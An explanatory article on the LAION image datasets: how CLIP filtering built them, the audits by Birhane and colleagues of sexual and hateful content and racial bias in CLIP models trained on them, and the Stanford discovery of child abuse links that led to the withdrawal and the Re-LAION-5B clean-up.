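# The LAION image datasets: the audits by Birhane, Boddeti and colleagues, the child abuse finding and the effects on open image generators

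## What are the LAION datasets, and what did the first audit find?

LAION (the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) is a German non-profit organisation that publishes very large lists of links to images on the web, each with a short description of the image. Developers use these lists to train AI models that connect pictures with language. The best known is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and run. LAION announced its first large dataset, LAION-400M, in August 2021, with about 400 million image links. LAION-5B, with about 5.85 billion, followed in March 2022. Outside researchers soon began to audit the datasets, examining what they contain and what models learn from them.

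LAION wanted to provide an open alternative to training data that OpenAI had not released. In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, an image generator, and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. It had trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and it released the trained model but not the pairs. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, LAION's announcement, put the largest open collections of the time at around 10 million pairs, too few for the best results. OpenAI's data is still unreleased, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) names the LAION family as the most common substitute. The two datasets were built differently. OpenAI looked for pairs that matched about 500,000 search terms and took at most 20,000 for each, which kept any one subject from dominating. LAION collected pairs from the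 web without these limits and used CLIP to filter them.

### From web page to dataset

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training pulls the embedding of a picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The match between an image *x* and a text *t* is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings *f(x)* and *g(t)*:

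$$s(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

Suppose a photograph of a dog in the snow has the caption "sun snow dog" on the web. The two embeddings point in similar directions, so the pair gets a fairly high score. A score of about 0.3 already counts as a good match. With the caption "cheap flights to Rome", the same photograph would score lower. The score reflects which words tended to appear beside which pictures in CLIP's training data, not whether the caption is true or the content decent. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen that training data.

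Schuhmann describes how LAION used this score to make LAION-400M:

1. Volunteers' computers went through files from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pulled out every image link that came with alt-text. Alt-text is the description that a web page attaches to an image, for instance for blind users' screen readers. The pages dated from 2014 to 2021.
2. The computers downloaded the images and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text, image files under 5 KB, and repeats of the same link and text.
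3. CLIP scored each remaining pair, and LAION threw out everything below 0.3. Schuhmann settled on that number by trying several and looking at how well the texts fitted.
4. CLIP then compared each image with a list of category words such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn". If the two closest words were both sexual, the image got the tag "NSFW" (not safe for work). If only one was, the tag read "UNSURE", and otherwise "UNLIKELY".
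5. Among the suspect images, LAION deleted those whose caption or content suggested children, and then those that suggested animals. Other pornography stayed in, with its tag.
6. LAION published a table of links, captions, tags, scores and image sizes, along with the CLIP embeddings and a search index. It did not publish the pictures, because it had no licence for them. Users run a download tool and fetch the pictures themselves.

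If a website deletes a photograph, anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will not get the photograph, but the deletion does not remove copies that earlier users made.

LAION-5B was built in much the same way, on a larger scale. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, started from about 50 billion candidate pairs. The CLIP step removed roughly 90% of them, with a slightly lower cut-off of 0.28 for English. This left 2.32 billion pairs in English (LAION-2B-en), 2.26 billion in more than a hundred other languages, and 1.27 billion with text too short for its language to be identified, often names of products or towns. The researchers name two sponsors: Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Beaumont (2022), in LAION's own announcement, *LAION-5B*, adds a third, doodlebot, and thanks all three for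 computing resources.

The lists worked as a substitute for OpenAI's data. Schuhmann and colleagues trained a small CLIP model on LAION-400M and tested it on ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark, without any training on the benchmark. It got 62.9% right, against 63.3% for OpenAI's model of the same size. For the largest size the gap was wider, 72.8% against 75.6%. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of CLIP filtering, describes a circularity in this process, in which OpenAI's CLIP selects the pairs and the open CLIP models then learn from that selection. The open models therefore see too many of the pairs that OpenAI's model scores too high and too few of those it scores too low.

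LAION also checked its NSFW tag by hand on 3,456 samples from LAION-400M. Twelve were NSFW, and the tag had caught four of them while also flagging 73 harmless images. Schuhmann described the tagging as cautious, accepting more false alarms to keep misses low, which is hard to reconcile with eight misses out of twelve. He also concluded that an NSFW rate under 1% was low enough "to make this not an issue". The rate in the sample was about 0.35%, which across 413 million pairs would be about 1.4 million images, though an estimate from twelve cases could easily be off by half.

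### The 2021 audit

Abeba Birhane of University College Dublin, Vinay Prabhu, an independent researcher, and Emmanuel Kahembwe of the University of Edinburgh were the first to examine LAION-400M at length. Prabhu and Birhane had earlier reported pornographic and voyeuristic pictures in ImageNet in *Large image datasets* (2020), and their work also found slurs among the labels of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection at MIT. Gizmodo reported that the creators of Tiny Images apologised and permanently took it offline after The Register, a technology news site, alerted MIT to the paper. Birhane's own account in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) also places the withdrawal after the paper's publication.

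Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, began their audit of LAION-400M by typing ordinary words into LAION's online search page, in the version available on 12 September 2021. "Big" and "small" returned images from pornographic websites. So did "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina" and "Black woman", and the family words "Aunty", "Mummy" and "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother). Some results showed rape, and others were doctored pictures of female celebrities. A second batch of queries, including "CEO", "beautiful", "terrorist" and "school girl", returned results that the researchers considered sexist or centred on white Europeans and Americans.

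Birhane and colleagues recognized that the search results might reflect the search engine rather than the dataset, since a search returns the nearest matches, not a random sample, and the search page itself ran on CLIP. They therefore downloaded the full table of links and captions and picked out every pair with a given word in its caption. Then they counted how many of those pairs also had one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot", in the caption or web address. "Desi", in the first row below, is a word for people of South Asian origin.

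| Word in the caption | Pairs found | Pairs with a listed term | Share | Of these, tagged "NSFW" by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 | 34% | 164 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 28% | 918 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 16% | 273 |

These shares are rough and probably too high. The audit describes a simple check for whether a term occurs in the text. If the check matches any run of letters, "hot" also matches "photo" and "hotel", which appear in many image addresses. Some of the 9,327 "Desi" pairs that LAION had tagged "UNLIKELY" may therefore have been innocent. Still, a tag that flagged only 164 of nearly 12,000 suspicious pairs looks weak, and LAION's own hand check had also suggested this. The low overall rate is compatible with the dreadful search results, because a million or so explicit images, concentrated around words for women and ethnic groups, are enough to fill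 the first page of results for those words.

In the table of captions, Birhane and colleagues also found harmless photographs with pornographic or abusive alt-text, including pictures of schoolgirls captioned with words that sexual predators search for. LAION's tag was based only on the image, so it could not catch these. Google had filtered its older dataset, Conceptual Captions (2018), more thoroughly, with separate filters for the image, the text and the two together. The image filters alone discarded more than 65% of candidates.

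The audit's strongest criticism was that LAION's CLIP score filter could delete a true caption and keep a false one. Birhane and colleagues tested two captions for a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. One called it a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag and scored 0.28. The other described a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" with the flag and scored 0.31. LAION's cut-off was 0.3, so it would have kept only the second caption. The researchers got a similar result with Barack Obama's official portrait. A caption calling him a former president scored below 0.3, but one calling him an illegal president born in Kenya scored above it.

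The two pictures show that the filter can score a stereotyped or false caption above an accurate one. The authors attributed the Collins result to gender biases in CLIP. They argued that such cases were easy to produce because CLIP had learned strong false associations, which could tilt the selection towards offensive pairs. But the two pictures don't isolate that cause. The housewife caption also mentions a smile and an orange suit, both visible in the photograph, and these details may have raised the score even without the word "housewife". Since the authors wrote the captions themselves, the test also can't show how often this happened with real web captions. They did have other grounds for suspicion. OpenAI had found in its own tests that CLIP put about 14% of images of Black people into categories such as "gorilla" or "criminal", and had warned in its documentation against untested uses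 of the model.

The audit established that LAION-400M contained this material, that it was easy to reach, and that neither the tag nor the CLIP score reliably kept it out. It gave examples but no rate for the dataset as a whole. The authors also ask how many images of sexual abuse are acceptable in a dataset of a billion, and calculate that 0.1% would be a million. That figure could be mistaken for an estimate, but it was part of a thought experiment. Two more years passed before anyone matched images in a LAION dataset to known child abuse material.

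Birhane and colleagues did not ask LAION to withdraw the dataset. They pointed out that retracted datasets keep circulating on file-sharing sites and appearing in new papers, and they praised LAION for giving people a view of data that large companies keep hidden. They wanted a stricter licence that would prohibit commercial use. They also worried about cost, because LAION had advertised that $5,000 would buy another billion pairs, and carefully cleaning that many would cost far more.

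### LAION's answer

LAION accepted much of this. Schuhmann and colleagues cite the audit as a reason for the better tagging in LAION-5B, and they concede that selecting by CLIP score may worsen CLIP's existing biases. The new NSFW classifier gave each image a probability of being unsafe. Beaumont reports that it was right on 96% of a balanced set of 3,000 hand-labelled images, and that it rated 2.9% of LAION-2B-en, about 67 million pairs, as more likely unsafe than not. A second classifier, Q16, looked for other disturbing content such as violence.

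LAION continued to tag offensive material and leave it in, however, unless it considered the material illegal. It reasoned that safety researchers need such samples and that users can filter for themselves. LAION's documents differed on how far users could trust the tags. Beaumont wrote that filtering with the tags removed almost all unsafe results, and that users could be confident an image generator trained on the data would not produce unexpectedly unsafe pictures. Schuhmann and colleagues warned users not to rely on the tags to create a "production-ready" subset.

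The announcement of LAION-400M carries a warning that the dataset is uncurated and for research only. The documentation for LAION-5B goes further: "under no circumstance should any models be put into production" on the dataset as it stands. But this was only advice, and LAION released the links and captions of LAION-5B under the same licence as before (CC-BY 4.0, which allows commercial use), not the stricter one the audit had asked for. Stability AI was one of the sponsors. The LAION-5B paper advises against using the dataset for products, but it also lists Stable Diffusion, which was already public by then, among the models trained on subsets of LAION-5B.

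LAION's main defence was that people can inspect open data. It argued that companies crawl the same web for private datasets that outsiders cannot check, whereas anyone can search LAION's lists, find their own photograph and ask for its removal. The 2021 audit is good evidence for this, since no outsider could have run it on OpenAI's 400 million pairs. The auditors made much the same point, but they disagreed with LAION about who should clean the data and whether that should happen before or after release.

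Birhane and Prabhu returned to LAION in 2023 with new colleagues. Birhane, a cognitive scientist who was by then a senior fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, wrote the first of the later papers, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data Swamps*, with Prabhu and Sang Han of the company Aksha.ai, and Vishnu Naresh Boddeti of Michigan State University (Mozilla Foundation, 2023). Boddeti is a computer scientist who works on computer vision and machine learning, the field that produced CLIP. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, joined them for a second paper that November.

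## Did hateful text and racial bias grow when the dataset grew?

LAION-2B-en has more than five times as many image-text pairs as LAION-400M. Birhane, Prabhu and Boddeti, with changing co-authors, wrote three papers on whether the larger dataset was also worse. The first, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a preprint from June of that year, examined the captions in both datasets and the CLIP models that others had trained on the datasets. They expanded the caption analysis for the NeurIPS machine learning conference later that year, and the model analysis for FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, in 2024. They found slightly more hateful text in the larger dataset, and this result is fairly solid. Their findings on racial bias are more dramatic but much less solid.

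### The caption audit

LAION had split LAION-400M into 32 files and LAION-2B-en into 128. Birhane and colleagues drew 100,000 captions at random from each file, which gave them 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. They ran the captions through pysentimiento, an open-source language toolkit with a classifier for misogyny and racism. The classifier gives each text separate scores between 0 and 1 for hateful speech, speech targeted at specific people, and aggression. For example, a headline about Biden's spending going to illegal immigrants scored 0.90 for hateful speech, 0.02 for targeted speech and 0.45 for aggression.

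The Hate Content Rate (HCR) is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold. For *N* captions, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the score of caption *i* and *τ* is the threshold:

$$\mathrm{HCR}(\tau)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(p_i>\tau)$$

The term after the summation sign equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 if it does not. The researchers calculated the rate for each of the three scores, and an "any of the three" rate, which counts a caption if at least one score exceeds the threshold.

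At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. Out of every 100,000 captions, the classifier flagged 298 in the smaller dataset and 344 in the larger. That is 46 more, or a relative rise of 15%. The researchers themselves report a rise of "nearly 12%", because they chose a more cautious comparison. The 95% confidence interval for LAION-400M ends at 0.304, the one for LAION-2B-en begins at 0.341, and they measured the gap between these nearest ends:

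$$\frac{0.341-0.304}{0.304}\approx 12\%$$

The larger dataset had the higher rate at every threshold, not only at 0.5. If the rates at 0.5 hold across the full datasets, about 1.2 million captions would be flagged in LAION-400M and 8 million in LAION-2B-en. Most of that increase is due to size, because LAION-2B-en would have had 6.9 million flagged captions at LAION-400M's rate.

The researchers also compared the datasets file by file and got an effect size (Cohen's d) of 2.64 for hateful speech, where 0.8 usually counts as large. Cohen's d divides the difference between the datasets by the spread between files, and files sampled at 100,000 captions each hardly differ from one another. The high value therefore shows that the difference is reliable, but the difference itself could still be small.

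It is less certain exactly what the classifier counted. Birhane and colleagues give 0.298% and 0.344% both as the "any of the three" rates and as the rates for hateful speech alone. The two sets of rates should differ, because some captions pass the threshold only for aggression or targeting. Examples in the preprint include a plea to burn a pair of trousers (0.52 for aggressive, 0.40 for hateful) and a joke on a personalised T-shirt (0.56 for targeted, 0.40 for hateful). Neither is hate speech in any ordinary sense, but both count under the "any of the three" rule.

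These rates are so low that if pysentimiento wrongly flags one harmless caption in a thousand, about a third of the flagged captions in LAION-400M are false alarms. Such mistakes could explain the rise only if they were more common in LAION-2B-en, which could happen if the two datasets contain different kinds of text. The researchers knew of no work on how pysentimiento handles different varieties of English, and they cite earlier research in which hate speech classifiers were more likely to rate tweets as abusive if they were in African-American English. They asked others to repeat the audit with different classifiers.

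### Was size the cause?

Size alone cannot raise the HCR, because a random sample of 400 million pairs from LAION-2B-en would have about the same HCR as the whole dataset. The audit compared two collections that LAION had assembled separately, and the smaller one is not part of the larger. The preprint's title refers to "scaling laws", but two datasets are too few to show what curve the rate follows as size increases.

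The researchers suggest two causes. LAION may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl the second time, and it had also lowered its CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28. In 2021 LAION had written that 0.28 or 0.29 often looked acceptable too, but that it preferred the "conservative value of 0.3". Birhane and colleagues found no clear reason for the later change and guessed that LAION wanted to get past five billion pairs. LAION's files list the CLIP score of every pair, so one could test the cut-off explanation by dropping all pairs below 0.3 from LAION-2B-en and recalculating the HCR. If the rate fell back to about 0.298%, the lower cut-off would be the likely cause, and a larger dataset with the old cut-off might have had no higher a share of hateful text than the first.

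LAION members had compared the two datasets differently six months before the preprint. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained one small CLIP model on LAION-400M and another on 400 million random pairs from LAION-2B-en. The models classified 63.4% and 63.6% of ImageNet images correctly, and the researchers concluded that the datasets could be treated as smaller and larger versions of the same dataset. That may be true for recognising objects, but 46 extra hateful captions in 100,000 would hardly change ImageNet accuracy, so the result does not contradict the caption audit.

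### What the image filter missed

The NeurIPS paper *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) added a test of LAION's NSFW filter, which rates only the image. The researchers applied LAION's recommended threshold of 0.5 to their sample from LAION-2B-en and compared the captions on either side. Among images that the filter marked unsafe, 6.25% of captions scored as hateful, and 0.24% still did among those it marked safe.

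The filter therefore removes some hateful captions even though it checks only images, because such captions tend to accompany explicit pictures. It lowers the rate of hateful captions from 0.344% to 0.24%, which is below the unfiltered rate in LAION-400M. But most of the flagged captions remain. The researchers found descriptions of sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive images, a pattern the 2021 audit had reported from individual examples. They recommended filtering text and images together. They also wanted dataset makers to publish the raw scores from several detectors, so that someone building an image generator for children's stories could filter more strictly than someone generating stock photos.

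### Sorting faces into eight labels

For the model audit, Birhane and colleagues used the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits of 597 people in the same grey T-shirt with a neutral expression. The people had consented, were paid, and had identified their own race and gender from a short list. The researchers tested which of eight labels CLIP models matched most closely to each portrait: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". They added "human being" themselves and took the other seven from OpenAI's own bias test of CLIP.

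They put each label into a sentence such as "A photo of a criminal" and measured its similarity *s* to the portrait. A standard formula (softmax) then turns the eight similarities into probabilities:

$$P_j=\frac{e^{100\,s_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{100\,s_k}}$$

The model picks the label with the highest probability. It has to choose one of the eight, so a result of "criminal" means only that the other seven labels fitted worse. Seven of the eight labels are offensive, and a model choosing at random would pick "human being" 12.5% of the time. The formula also magnifies small differences. If one label's similarity score is 0.02 higher than another's, the same as the gap between LAION's two cut-offs, that label becomes more than seven times as probable.

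The 2023 preprint focused on ViT-L-14, the largest model design then available in versions trained on both datasets. The version trained on LAION-400M labelled 14% of the Black men "criminal" (13 of 93), while the version trained on LAION-2B-en labelled 77% (72 of 93). For Black women, the rate rose from 21% to 41%. Across all 597 portraits, the share labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%. Accuracy on ImageNet rose, and the researchers argued that developers who track only such benchmarks will miss harms of this kind.

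A year later, in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 14 saved versions of five model designs, which they call 14 models. Only three of the designs existed for both datasets. The table shows how often "criminal" was the top label, first with LAION-400M and then with LAION-2B-en.

| Model | Black men | White men | Black women | White women |
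|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | 89% → 49% | 63% → 27% | 44% → 33% | 13% → 21% |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | 99% → 80% | 89% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 9% → 1% |
| ViT-L-14 (large) | 12% → 77% | 8% → 61% | 21% → 41% | 2% → 23% |

For Black men, the large model's rate rose by 65 percentage points, while the smaller models' rates fell by 40 and 20. Birhane and colleagues concluded that the effect of more data depends on the size of the model. They may be right, but they tested only one large design, and something peculiar to its training could have produced the same pattern.

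The falls in the smaller models are probably overstated. The LAION-400M percentages for these models match whole numbers of portraits only if each is an average over four saved versions, which suggests that the researchers included two variant designs that had no LAION-2B-en counterpart. The researchers' separate breakdown by label gives smaller falls for Black men, of 31 points for ViT-B-16 and 19 for ViT-B-32.

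In this breakdown, Black men's top labels in the large model shifted mostly from "suspicious person", which lost 65 points, to "criminal", which gained 63. "Human being" gained 1 point, so the shift from "human being" to "criminal" that the preprint had described, especially for Black faces, did not occur among Black men. "Human being" did lose 15 points among Black women, but its overall decline came mainly from White women, who lost 56 points, and Latinas, who lost 41. Asian men gained 50.

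The ape labels hardly ever scored highest in any of the three designs, and no group's rate for any of these labels changed by more than 2 points. But in their abstract, the researchers present a decline in such labels as one effect of scale.

The gap between groups is a better measure of racial bias than the overall rate. In the large model, use of the "criminal" label rose by 63 points for Black men and 54 for White men, so the gap widened by 9. In ViT-B-32, it fell by 19 points for Black men and 33 for White men, so the gap widened by 14. In ViT-B-16, the gap barely changed. The evidence that bias grew is therefore more consistent in the gaps than in the overall rates, though it comes from three comparisons with fewer than a hundred men in each group.

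A side experiment, in which the large model classified people by race and gender, provides even less evidence. Birhane and colleagues report that the model misclassified Latino people as Asian more often after training on the larger dataset. The rate rose from 12.5% to 17.9% for women and from 7.7% to 11.5% for men, which amounts to three more women and two more men.

### The authors' caveats and the length of training

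Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the face test is fragile, writing that the models' brittleness allows for "trivially flipping the results to favor another narrative", for instance by replacing "human being" with a synonym, rewording the sentence or choosing a different design. They made the same point in the 2023 preprint, where they named the smaller ViT-B models as one way to flip the results, and in 2024 those models did flip them. They defend the test by saying that they used default settings, example code from the official repository and an easy set of portraits, and still got ugly results. This is a good argument against using such models to judge people, but a weaker one for their further claim that the damage "could be directly attributed to dataset scaling".

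The compared models also differed in how long they had trained. The LAION-400M versions went through their dataset 32 times, or about 13 billion samples. The LAION-2B-en version of ViT-L-14 trained on 32 billion samples, about two and a half times as many, although it went through its dataset only about 14 times. The smaller models differed in much the same way. Birhane and colleagues list the number of training rounds and the batch size (how many pairs a model processes at once) among the things that could have influenced the outcome, but they did not separate these from the effect of the data.

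The length of training can change how two datasets compare. Cherti and colleagues tested ViT-B-32 on 35 image classification tasks. After 13 billion samples, the model trained on LAION-2B-en did no better than the one trained on LAION-400M (45.5% against 46.2%). After 34 billion, it was ahead by 4 points. Longer training could also affect which label a model gives a face. Cherti and colleagues trained ViT-L-14 on both datasets for equal lengths, so running the 597 portraits through those models would give a fairer comparison and take little compute.

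### Later tests

Other researchers have since tried different faces and labels. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared OpenCLIP models trained on the two LAION datasets, using nearly 11,000 portraits from the FairFace collection and 4,934 pictures of people in everyday scenes. The large model gave crime-related labels to 3% of the FairFace portraits with either training dataset. For the everyday scenes, the rate was 8% with LAION-400M and 7% with LAION-2B-en. Neither set of images showed an increase like the one from 14% to 77%, which suggests that the earlier increase depended heavily on the particular labels and portraits.

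The crime labels did become more uneven across racial groups, however. Al Sahili and colleagues took pairs of groups and divided the difference between their rates by the lower rate. A score of 4 therefore means that one group gets the label five times as often as the other. For the large model, the average score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 on FairFace and from 2.2 to 4.6 on the everyday scenes. For the small model, it fell on FairFace and rose on the everyday scenes. The researchers conclude that more LAION data increases bias. Their results support this for race in the large model, but not in every case, and when rates are as low as 3%, a few images can change the ratio considerably. They also used publicly released models, so the difference in training length probably affects their comparison as well.

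A study with much larger datasets avoids that problem. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), the researchers trained every model on 100 billion examples in total and varied only how many were distinct, from 1 billion to 100 billion. More distinct examples did not remove the models' tendency to match random images with "Male" rather than "Female" or weaken their associations between gender and occupation. They did reduce the differences in accuracy between groups. This is evidence against the hope that the web's prejudices average out at scale, a hope that Birhane and colleagues also criticize, but it does not show that scale makes prejudice worse.

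Some subtler biases may appear only with a lot of training data. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested 43 CLIP models for snap judgements about faces. Only models trained on the largest dataset reproduced human-like impressions of traits a photograph cannot show, such as trustworthiness.

How developers choose data seems to matter at least as much as how much they use. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, studied 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that the training data predicted how biased a model was. Sarridis and Kompatsiaris (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 models and found that curated datasets improved results by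 up to 25% over uncurated ones of similar size. Their study tested whether models rely on misleading cues in a picture, not whether models attach racist labels to faces, so it is only indirect evidence that careful selection reduces racial bias.

Birhane and colleagues also did not show in the three papers that the extra hateful text caused the rise in bias. An extra 46 hateful captions per 100,000 seems a small cause for a jump from 14% to 77%. A more direct approach is to count which people appear beside which words. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) makes this possible for the smaller dataset. It marks more than 276 million regions in the images, with labels for perceived gender and race, and reports harmful associations in the data. Similar labels for LAION-2B-en would show whether Black men appear beside words for crime more often there than in LAION-400M.

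## How did child abuse images get into LAION-5B, and what did LAION do?

Birhane and colleagues could count hateful captions on their own computers, but nobody could check for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the same way, because in the United States it is a crime to search for or view such images, even for research. People who suspected that LAION's datasets linked to CSAM had only captions and anecdotes as evidence. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studies harmful uses of technology, found a legal way to check. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published on 20 December, he counted 3,226 suspected entries in LAION-5B, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008.

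### How Thiel searched without looking

The work started with a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a caption in LAION-5B that seemed to describe child exploitation. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), Champandard also noticed that someone had flagged an entry in August 2022 on Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. An engineer on LAION-5B replied seven months later that the link was dead, but removed the entry anyway. When Champandard raised the matter publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, answered that people had spent a lot of time looking for child sexual abuse material and had found none.

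Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that his method relied on hashes, which are digital fingerprints calculated from an image. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of images they have confirmed as abuse, so software can recognise a copy without anyone looking at it. A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, identifies one exact file and changes completely if someone resizes the picture or saves it again. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service uses perceptual hashes, which depend on what the picture looks like and still match after small changes.

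In September 2023 Thiel's team ran the first suspicious examples through PhotoDNA and got no match. The researchers then picked out the entries they thought most likely to be illegal, partly by using LAION's own NSFW scores, and sent the web addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched the pictures itself and checked them for matches. The researchers passed any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may lawfully view such images, and C3P confirmed or rejected them. The team used confirmed matches to help choose more entries to check.

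Hash lists contain only known images, so the team also used a classifier from Thorn, a child safety non-profit, to look for new ones. C3P checked the images that the classifier rated most suspicious. The team also compared the exact hashes in the dataset's metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed no abuse content and reported the addresses to NCMEC and C3P so that the source images could be removed.

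PhotoDNA accepts about five requests a second by default, so checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the study covered just over 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset. The team chose entries that looked suspicious, so multiplying the result by 200 would not give a total for the whole dataset.

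Some of the 2,218 suspected entries that were not confirmed may still have linked to child abuse images. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, and C3P could not examine an image behind a dead link, even if the stored hash matched. The report describes its count as a significant undercount because of the dead links, incomplete hash lists and imperfect classifiers.

Only about one entry in 1.8 million linked to a suspected child abuse image. But anyone who had downloaded the pictures for the full dataset probably had illegal images on their disks.

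### Why LAION's filters missed them

The images came from Common Crawl, like the rest of the dataset, because abuse material also circulates on ordinary websites, including large social platforms. Many platforms check a picture against hash lists only when a user uploads it. Thiel suspects that users uploaded much of the material before platforms introduced these checks or before the lists included its hashes. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, said it was up to LAION to scan and filter what it took.

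LAION had tried to filter out child abuse images with CLIP and a list of words. Thiel considered some of the words sensible and others useless, because they named legal concepts that an image model does not recognise. He told Hendrix that if LAION had consulted a child safety organisation, it could have removed "100% of all known samples" while assembling the dataset. At that stage LAION had copies of the pictures, so it could have calculated perceptual hashes as well as exact ones.

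LAION's leaders knew by 2021 that their data might include links to child abuse images. 404 Media found a message from that year on LAION's public chat server in which the lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote that distributing such a link might itself be illegal. He said LAION had tried to remove the images, but there was "no guarantee all of them are out". The message suggests that LAION knew its filters could fail, but not that it knew of particular images. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, told Bloomberg in 2023 that he was unaware of any child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B but had not reviewed the data in great depth.

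### The withdrawal

On 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out, LAION took its datasets, including LAION-400M, offline. The Register noted that LAION first announced "regular maintenance procedures", without mentioning the study, and promised to bring the datasets back in the second half of January. In a statement the same day, LAION (2023) referred to press reports about the Stanford research. It also said, after speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of such data.

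In its account of the clean-up, LAION (2024) complained that it had heard of the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, and that Stanford had by then known about the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION beforehand. Gizmodo reported that LAION acted after receiving an advance copy.

Computer security researchers usually tell the maker of a faulty product first, so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of the fault. By that standard LAION had a fair complaint, since earlier notice could have stopped new downloads some weeks sooner, though it would not have removed the copies that users already had. But the earlier complaint on Hugging Face had gone unanswered for seven months, which weakens the case for reporting privately first.

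LAION also couldn't simply delete the illegal links and publish the rest, because anyone with the old version could have compared the two and obtained a list of abuse images. Thiel had begun the project hoping to clean the dataset, but this problem helped persuade him that it needed a much more drastic overhaul.

### Re-LAION-5B

LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. In early 2023, it had calculated exact hashes for the original images to protect users against people who might swap the picture behind a link. To clean the dataset, it compared these hashes with lists from C3P, Thiel and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to get child abuse images taken down, so LAION staff did not have to open any suspect links.

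| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but some entries were on more than one list, and LAION gives the total as 2,236. It says these include all 1,008 confirmed entries from the Stanford report.

LAION removed the 2,236 links together with tens of millions of others, so that comparing the old and new datasets would not reveal which entries were illegal. The "research" version leaves out about 65 million entries that both the NSFW classifier and a text filter flagged. The "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million, including most of the pornography. People who still have the old dataset can delete whatever is missing from the new one. LAION puts the new total at 5.53 billion pairs, about 320 million fewer than before, but the removals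 it describes account for little more than half of that reduction.

Users now have to state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. LAION strongly advises against building products with it, but the Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use, as the old licence did. LAION has still not adopted the stricter licence that Birhane and colleagues asked for in 2021.

### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

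LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to potential CSAM known to its partners in July 2024. It reasons that the lists cover everything C3P and IWF knew of on the public web and that many of the links are dead. In its summary, LAION goes further, saying the figure "clearly refutes" claims of many thousands of links.

The table gives a reason to doubt this. The more than 16 million hashes from C3P and IWF matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 entries that LAION removed, so at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only Thiel's list. Some of these may be images that Thiel's classifier had newly found, others may be altered copies of known images, and some may not be illegal. But if one researcher could add that many by searching 0.5% of the dataset, a search of the rest might well have added more.

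Exact hashes also fail to match a picture that a website has resized or re-saved, and LAION did not use perceptual hashes. This may be why Thiel's 3,114 hashes produced only 1,714 matches. The 65 million precautionary removals probably took out many entries that the hashes missed, so Re-LAION-5B may be cleaner than the matching alone suggests, but they do not make 2,236 a better estimate of what was in LAION-5B.

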